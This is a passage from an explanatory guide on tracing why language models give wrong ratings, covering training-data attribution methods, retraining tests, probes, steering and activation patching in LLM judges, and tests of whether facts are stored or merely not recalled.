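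For a model with billions of weights, H has too many entries to store. One common method, EK-FAC, replaces H with a simpler approximation for each layer of the network. Another, TRAK, compresses the slopes into far fewer numbers. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses them further, which made it possible to run attribution on a 70-billion-weight model for 3.8 million post-training examples. The full training data of the largest OLMo 2 model contain over 800 times as many documents. Methods that train many models on different subsets of the data avoid approximating H, but they are practical only for small models.

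### How well attribution works

Since the true effects are unknown, researchers check the estimates indirectly. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes the linear datamodeling score, which tests predictions about other training runs. For this test, the researchers train 100 models from scratch, each on a random half of a collection of 232,585 passages. They predict each model's output from the attribution scores of the passages in its half, then compare the predictions with the actual outputs. This check reveals little about facts that many passages repeat. If ten passages contain the same claim, a random half leaves out all ten only about one time in 1,000.

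Another approach is to teach a model invented facts, so that the source of each answer is known. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-4B in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. One of their tests used 50 made-up functions. An attribution method's score was the share of the N training documents teaching a function that it ranked in its top N. With one document per function, two gradient-based methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, scored about 0.9 and 0.70. With 50, TRAK fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC to 0.45. Adding documents that looked like the test question but described other functions reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. On a second task with invented sorting rules, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32. BM25, which only compares words, did well throughout, partly because every function had a distinctive name.

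Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to averaging. The usual methods average over every token in a document, but only a few of those tokens teach the fact. The standard loss makes this worse by multiplying each token's slope by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned the fact so well that p = 0.99 for the crucial token, that token gets almost no weight. Removing this factor and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised the scores of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

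They also tested the change on a separate set of facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. Deleting TRAK's choices reduced accuracy by 8% with the original version and by 40% without the 1 − p factor. For EK-FAC, the reduction grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. These results are encouraging, but they come from training on small sets of facts, not pretraining on trillions of tokens.

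Others doubt that influence functions work on large models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested them on several tasks and concludes that they "consistently perform poorly in most settings". Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, found that no method was best on every task and that simpler methods were sometimes competitive. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports more positive results. Removing the documents picked by its new method and retraining hurt the model's prediction of the text in question more than removing BM25's picks did, but this test covered only four generated texts. It would be unwise to trust a list of influential documents for a party rating unless someone had tested it by retraining.

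### When either of two documents is enough

Some of the disagreement comes from what the tests count as correct. In the test with 50 documents per function, all 50 count as sources. But removing any one of them would probably leave the answer unchanged, so a method that perfectly estimated each document's effect could score poorly.

An invented case with two hostile pages, A and B, shows the problem:

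| Pages in the training data | Rating if either page is enough | Rating if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| A only | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| B only | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Neither | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If either page alone is enough to raise the rating by 1.4, removing only A or only B changes nothing, so each page gets zero credit. If the increase requires both pages, removing either one lowers the rating by 1.4, so the two effects add up to 2.8, twice the actual error.

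Shapley's rule gives each page a credit of 0.7 in both cases. The credits now add up to 1.4, but they no longer show that deleting one page would fix the error in the second case but not in the first.

Measuring groups of documents fixes the first problem, because removing A and B together shows the full effect of 1.4. But someone has to choose which groups to test. If 200 documents mention the party, there are 19,900 pairs, and the number of groups of all sizes has 61 digits. A group effect of zero doesn't rule out the claim as a cause either, because copies of it that the search missed would stay in the data and could keep the rating at 7.4.

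Removing a large group of documents carries a different risk, which is that the rating may look corrected only because the model has lost its information about the party. Suppose the investigator removes every document that names the party and the rating falls from 7.4 to 6.0. The model may now give 6.0 to any party missing from its training data. A better test is to remove only the documents that call the party extremist and compare the result with that of removing the same number of neutral documents about it. Even a clear difference wouldn't show how much each hostile document contributed.

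### Tracing the small party's rating

Suppose OLMo 2 places the small party at 7.4 and the experts place it at 6.0. A search finds 310 training documents that name the party, and the investigator reads them and finds that 12 discuss its economic programme. The model's training data therefore included at least 12 documents about the programme. If parties that the model places correctly typically have thousands of such documents, thin coverage becomes a more likely cause of the error. But the count doesn't show that more text would have corrected the rating, and the search may have missed documents that use another name for the party or are in another language.

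Suppose the model's rationale calls the party "a far-right splinter movement", and OLMoTrace finds those words on four pages about the party. The investigator can conclude that the model trained on this description and can read the pages, which may reveal that all four copied one press release. The match doesn't show that the description produced the rating of 7.4. If OLMoTrace had found nothing, the model could still have learned the same idea from differently worded pages.

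An attribution method might then rank the 20 documents that did most to raise the rating. If three of them are about another party with a similar name, that is a useful lead, because a search for the small party would not have found them. At this stage the investigator knows only that the method predicts a lower rating without these documents.

To test the prediction, they could take a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the 20 documents and continue training it several times with them and several times without them. They should also train it without 20 other documents about parties. If the average rating is 7.4 with all the documents, 6.9 without the suspected ones and 7.4 without the others, then the suspected documents together account for about 0.5 of the error of 1.4 in that part of training. This would be good evidence about OLMo 2, but GPT-6 Luna could rate the same party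 7.4 for a different reason.

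## Examining the computation inside the model

Retraining can show that certain documents raised a party's rating, but not what the model does with the party's name when a user asks for that rating. An investigator who has the weights can record the calculation that turns the prompt into a rating of 7.4, and can alter it partway through to see whether the rating changes.

### Layers, states and directions

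A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, often 32 in small open models. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update from these lists and adds it to them. Within a layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token, which include the probability of each possible score.

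A direction is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as the state, that an investigator can compare with the state. Suppose the state had only two numbers, (3, 1), and the direction were (0.6, 0.8). The reading along that direction would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. If readings are usually high for right-wing parties and low for left-wing ones, the state contains information about a party's left-right position.

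The investigator can also change the state and then run the remaining layers as usual. Adding twice the direction gives (4.2, 2.6), which raises the reading to 4.6. If the rating moves to the right, the change caused it.

A probe is a formula trained to read something from the state, and steering means adding a direction to the state or subtracting one. A successful probe shows only that the state contains the information. The rating may not depend on that information, which could be something like the language of the prompt. Steering tests whether changing the state changes the rating, so it comes closer to explaining why a rating was wrong.

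### Directions that bias a judge's scores

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used both methods on models that score answers from 1 to 10. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, on subjects from school mathematics to medicine, and had six models write the answers. They then added seven kinds of cue that shouldn't affect the score, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. For example, a note might say that 96% of previous reviewers had rated the answer highly, or that only 19% had.

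A bad review could be a legitimate reason to lower a score, so the researchers had graduate students compare answers with and without the cues for six of the seven kinds of cue. Every average was between 2.94 and 3.04 on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality.

All seven model judges gave lower scores to answers with unfavourable cues, by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 5.84 to 4.28 when the note reported bad reviews, but it also fell to 5.38 when the note reported good ones, so its scores weren't simply following the reviews.

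To find out what the cues did inside Llama-3.1-8B, Xu and colleagues recorded its state at the last token before the score, with and without each cue. They used pairs in which the cue had clearly changed the score, and summarised the differences between the two states as a direction for each kind of cue. They then added each direction to the state while the model scored an answer with no cue.

The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the original and new score distributions. This is the average number of points that scores must move to turn the original distribution into the new one.

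| Unfavourable cue | Cue added to the text | Cue's own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reviews from others | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author from a disliked group | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Raw AI output, never reviewed | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The last three columns used changes of the same size, so size alone can't explain the effect of a cue's own direction. The researchers also subtracted a cue's direction from the model's state while it read an answer with that cue, and the scores moved back towards their original distribution. For three kinds of cue, this removed 45% to 54% of the shift on answers they hadn't used to define the direction. Having a language model rewrite the answer in neutral terms removed only 9% to 15%.

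They also used the directions to predict which answers would lose at least one point because of a cue. On three benchmarks not used in training, a simple formula based on the readings reached an AUROC of 0.82, while GPT-4o mini, given only the text, reached about 0.63. A more complex predictor that used many more measurements did better than the simple formula on the benchmarks used in training, but reached only 0.75 on the unseen ones.

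An AUROC of 0.82 would be useful for choosing which scores to check. But the study has no expert ratings, and it counts as failures only drops from the score that the same judge gave without the cue, so the predictor wasn't trained to detect when Llama-3.1-8B overrates an article that contains no cue. The steering and prediction results also come only from Llama-3.1-8B. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns in the states of Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, but didn't report steering either model.

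### How two evaluators reach a rating

Steering shows that a direction can move a rating, but it reveals little about how the model gets from the text to the number. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) tried to trace that process in Themis and Prometheus, two open models that other researchers had trained specifically to evaluate text. Themis is based on Llama-3-8B and Prometheus on Mistral-7B. Both have 32 layers.

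The models rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. GPT-4o had put one error into a copy of each summary, such as a wrong preposition, a misspelling, a swapped name or a changed number. Each of the three samples had 200 pairs of summaries for each of eight error types. Because each pair differed in a known place, Vasava and Jiang could trace what the error changed inside the models.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the model on the faulty summary, but at one point replaced part of its calculation with the corresponding part from the run on the correct summary. The effect is

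(X patched − X faulty) / (X correct − X faulty)

where X is a measure of the model's answer, such as its expected score. Suppose the correct summary gets 4.2 and the faulty one 3.2. If the patch raises the faulty summary's score to 3.7, the effect is 0.5. That part of the calculation carries enough information about the error to account for half the difference.

In both models, the early MLPs registered the error at the word where it occurred. Attention in the middle layers then carried information about the error to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the rating. In Themis, patching an MLP at that final position had an average effect of 0.010 below layer 15 and 0.151 from layer 15 up, so the later MLPs did much more to turn the information into a rating.

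To find where in the model the rating formed, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the state at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. The five possible ratings had almost no probability until about layer 22. Their probability then rose steeply, most sharply at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. These layers were the same for all eight types of error and for a second set of news summaries.

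Part of the rise at layer 26 may reflect Themis becoming likely to write any number at all, rather than the choice between a 2 and a 4, because the combined probability of all five ratings was close to zero before the rise. The logit lens can also miss a rating that an earlier layer represents in a different form, as Vasava and Jiang acknowledge, so the rating may be determined before layer 26.

They also switched off each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the small units that make up attention, one at a time. In Themis, 30% of the heads with a noticeable effect were in layers 10 and 11, compared with about 6% if they were spread evenly across layers. Some of these heads pushed the rating towards the one for the faulty summary, and others pushed it away from it. In Prometheus, 40% were in layers 10 to 15, about twice what an even spread would give.

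The two models differed most in their last MLP, which pushed strongly towards the final rating in Themis and against it in Prometheus. They also rated the same errors differently. A swapped name typically led to a 2 from Themis and a 1 from Prometheus, while a misspelling led to a 3 from Themis and a 4 from Prometheus.

The researchers ran the same tests on Llama-3-8B before its training as an evaluator. It already had much of the same structure, but its early MLPs had a larger effect at the final position (0.056), and the sharpest rise came at layer 28. A similar comparison could help test whether post-training taught a model to avoid extreme ratings. If the version without post-training avoids them just as much, post-training is less likely to be the cause.

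Vasava and Jiang's study leaves out a serious kind of wrong rating, in which the evaluator overlooks an error such as a changed number and gives the summary a 5. Patching can't measure an effect if the two summaries in a pair get almost the same score, so the researchers dropped those pairs. Only about 25% to 40% of the pairs with readability errors remained, and 50% to 70% of those with factual errors. The findings therefore describe how the models respond to errors they detect. They don't cover larger evaluators, summaries with several errors or other kinds of text.

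### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

Both studies are about reading tasks, where the researchers could make two versions of a text and compare what happened inside the model. In a recall task, there is no corrected version of "Workers' Alliance" to compare it with, and researchers often need to find out whether the weights contain the relevant facts at all.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had stored particular facts, without access to the models' weights. They gave 13 models the passages leading up to 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing fact, without reasoning first. A fact counted as stored if the model got it right in more than half of its gradable attempts at either task.

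The researchers also asked the model four questions about each fact without showing it the passage. The missing detail was the answer to two of the questions and was given in the other two. For example, they asked where the band Oasis played its first show, and which band played its first show at that club. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if it usually answered all four correctly.

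The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Recall was worse for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of the stored facts, it could directly recall 63.3% from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% from the most-viewed pages.

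The size of this recall gap depends partly on the scoring rules. A model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests, but as knowing the fact only if it passed all four. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each of the four would pass them all for only 75% of facts. But the same rules applied to obscure and popular subjects, so they don't easily explain why recall was so much worse for obscure ones. When models could choose answers from a list, they also did about as well on the backward questions as on the others, which suggests that they had stored much of the information.

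This makes larger errors on small parties harder to interpret. With an older or smaller model, the facts may really be missing. With a recent large one, they could well be stored but hard to reach. (A small regional party may still be more obscure than anything in this test, since every fact came from English-language Wikipedia and survived a web check.)

Letting the model reason first can help distinguish facts it stored but failed to recall from facts it never stored. Among models trained to reason, this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most about 20% of those not stored. If the rates are roughly 50% and 10%, and reasoning corrects a model's answer about the party's tax policy, the odds that the fact was stored rise fivefold. If reasoning doesn't correct the answer, the odds fall only to just over half their previous value (0.5/0.9).

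If the model's weights are open, the investigator can look for the fact more directly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. They then trained a probe on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the model's internal state.

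For each question, they measured how often a method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The probe did better than every method based on the model's output probabilities, by an average relative margin of 40%. For 9% of questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. The probe, which reads the model's internal state, ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "BMW" near the bottom. This suggests that the model had the right information but a stronger association overrode it. Its output alone would suggest that it lacked the information.

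An investigator could test the model's knowledge of the party in the same way, by listing several possible tax policies, training a probe on facts about other parties, and checking whether the probe ranked the right policy first. If it did, missing data probably wouldn't explain that part of the error. If it didn't, the fact might be missing from the model, or the probe might be too simple to find it.

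A model may recognise a party's name from hundreds of election tables without having learned anything about the party's policies, so recognition needs a separate test. A probe trained to distinguish the names of well-documented parties from invented ones could show whether "Workers' Alliance" produces an internal state more like those of the well-documented parties. A familiar name with no retrievable policies would suggest that the training data contained little about the party beyond its name. An unfamiliar name would suggest that the model inferred the rating from the words in the name. The two groups would need names of similar length and wording, or the probe might learn to detect unusual words instead of familiar parties.

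These tests would separate three cases that can all lead to the same 7.4:

| Test | Policy never stored | Stored but not recalled | Recalled but not used in the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a passage about the party | Usually wrong | Often right | Right |
| Answer a direct question about the policy | Usually wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Rank possible policies with a probe | Little better than chance | Often right | Often right |
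| Add the policy to the prompt | Rating should improve | Rating should improve | Rating may not change |

Many users would try the test in the last row first, but it can't distinguish between the first two columns. The table covers one fact at a time, whereas a left-right rating draws on many. A model might have stored the party's tax policy but not its position on immigration, so the investigator would have to repeat the tests for each policy that might matter.

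### Why an internal explanation may be wrong

Information that a probe can read may not affect the answer. In the bus example, the right company was readable from Gemma's state, but the model would still have answered "BMW" about three times in four. If an investigator found a party's true position in the state in the same way, it would be wrong to conclude that the rating came from that position.

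Steering only partly answers this objection, because a large enough push may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. Xu and colleagues limited the strength of the push so that at least 93% of outputs were still valid scores. Even so, adding the direction for bad reviews moved the scores about twice as far as the actual note did (3.43 compared with 1.66). This shows that a strong push along the direction can change the scores, but not how much of the note's effect normally passes through it. Subtracting the direction gives better evidence, because the researchers started from states that real text had produced. Doing so undid only about half of the shift, so other parts of the model's computation may have produced the rest.

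A harder problem is that several internal explanations can fit the same behaviour. Suppose that, for small changes, the score depends on the state h through some fixed pattern w, so that

score = w · h + constant

Adding a direction v with strength α then changes the score by α(w · v). Any direction for which w · v isn't zero will change the score, and a 4,096-dimensional space has infinitely many such directions. Finding one of them doesn't show that the model uses it.

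The comparison with random directions is also a weaker test than it looks. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given pattern. (A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they're at right angles.) Pushing in a random direction will therefore change the score little, while almost any direction related to scoring will change it more. For this reason, Xu and colleagues also tried the directions for other cues. These moved the scores about 40% as far as the direction for the correct cue did, so the cues seem to share part of their effect, while the rest is specific to each cue.

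Their own results could support quite different accounts. They estimated the directions in six ways, which fell into two families. The directions were nearly the same within a family, with cosines of at least 0.91, but differed more between families, with cosines of 0.55 to 0.65 (angles of roughly 50 to 57 degrees). Directions from both families could steer the model. For the note about bad reviews, one direction worked best at layer 7, another at layer 15 and a third at layer 31. Someone who had tried only one of them might have named its best layer as the source of the bias.

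Xu and colleagues claim that their directions are sufficient to control the bias, but not that they are the model's only route to it. More detailed experiments could narrow down which routes the model uses by blocking one at a time and checking whether the effect survives. But when one part of the model is blocked, another may take over, making the blocked part look less important than it was.

The attention heads in Themis raise a similar difficulty. If one head lowers the rating by 0.5 and another raises it by 0.4, together they lower it by only 0.1, but switching off the first would raise it by 0.5. The claim that the first head caused half a point of the error would be true of that experiment but misleading about how the model reached its rating.

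Another limitation is that the bias directions summarise thousands of answers, so the model's state in a single answer may have moved quite differently from the average. At layer 25, the most important direction for each kind of cue accounted for only 39% to 47% of the variation between answers in how the state moved, and it took five directions to account for 83% to 89%.

The investigator can test the direction on the misrated article. Suppose an open model gives an article 2*, the experts gave it 4*, and a probe suggests that the model lowered the score because of the article's short sentences. If subtracting the "short sentences" direction from the model's activations raises the expected score from 2.1 to only 2.3, the direction explains little of the error. If the score rises to 3.6, the explanation is much stronger, provided that subtracting random directions or those for unrelated features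 doesn't have a similar effect. As with an edited prompt, the investigator should also test the change on articles that the model already scores correctly, in case it raises every score.

### Stand-in models

All of this requires open weights. If GPT-6 Luna gave the 7.4, the investigator can only look inside another model and hope it works the same way.

Findings from one model may partly carry over to others. All seven judges in the study by Xu and colleagues, including closed models such as GPT-4.1, penalised unfavourable cues. The researchers also compared the bias directions inside the three open models, after rotating the models' states into a common space. For three kinds of cue, the cosines between models were 0.47 to 0.62, far above the roughly zero expected by chance but below the 0.91 or more between estimates from the same family within Llama-3.1-8B. When two directions have a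 cosine of 0.55, only about 30% of the squared length of one lies along the other (0.55² ≈ 0.30). The researchers expect a correction developed on one model to work less well on another.

Ratings emerge at almost the same depth in Themis and Prometheus, but the two models' last layers push in opposite directions. An investigator who studied Themis in place of Prometheus would get the sequence of steps roughly right but would be wrong about what the last layers do.

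Size may be the biggest problem with using a stand-in model for recall tasks. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion weights, failed to store 23%. The strongest closed models failed to store 2% to 5%. Gemma 3 might therefore give a wrong rating because it never stored the party's tax policy, while a closed model might give the same rating because it stored the policy but failed to recall it. Studying the stand-in would then give the wrong explanation for the closed model's error.

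A result from one model may not hold for another, even one of similar size. Gekhman and colleagues found that the gap between what the probe could read and what could be read from the output probabilities averaged 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, although the two models are about the same size.

A good stand-in for a closed model should at least make the same errors. Several models chose the same wrong answers to genetics questions, but GPT-4o and Llama erred in opposite directions on the V-Dem codes. The right measure is how often the stand-in makes the same error as the closed model on the same case, compared with how often other models do. Suppose the closed model and the stand-in each misplace 30 of 100 parties. If their errors were independent, they would share about 9. If they share 20, but an unrelated third model also misplaces 30 and shares 19 of them with the closed model, most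 of the overlap probably comes from parties that are hard for every model.

The two models' errors should also go in the same direction and respond to the same edits. Suppose steering experiments on an open model suggest that the word "National" in the party's name pushes its rating to the right. If the same is true of GPT-6 Luna, it should place the party further left when the prompt uses the party's initials, and it should place other parties with "National" in their names too far right. Using initials should not shift its ratings of parties whose names contain no political words. The investigator can check all three predictions from the ratings alone.

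If they hold, and the same direction appears in open models from several developers, it's reasonable to believe that the name affects the closed model's rating too. But this evidence wouldn't justify saying that GPT-6 Luna processes the name at layer 26, or even that it has a single direction for the name, because many different computations could produce the same results on the three tests.

If GPT-6 Luna still rates the party at 7.4 when the initials are used, the explanation probably doesn't apply to GPT-6 Luna, however well it works in the stand-in. Before drawing that conclusion, the investigator should check that the model recognises the initials. A stand-in that rates the party at 4.5 is an even poorer choice because it doesn't make the error being investigated.
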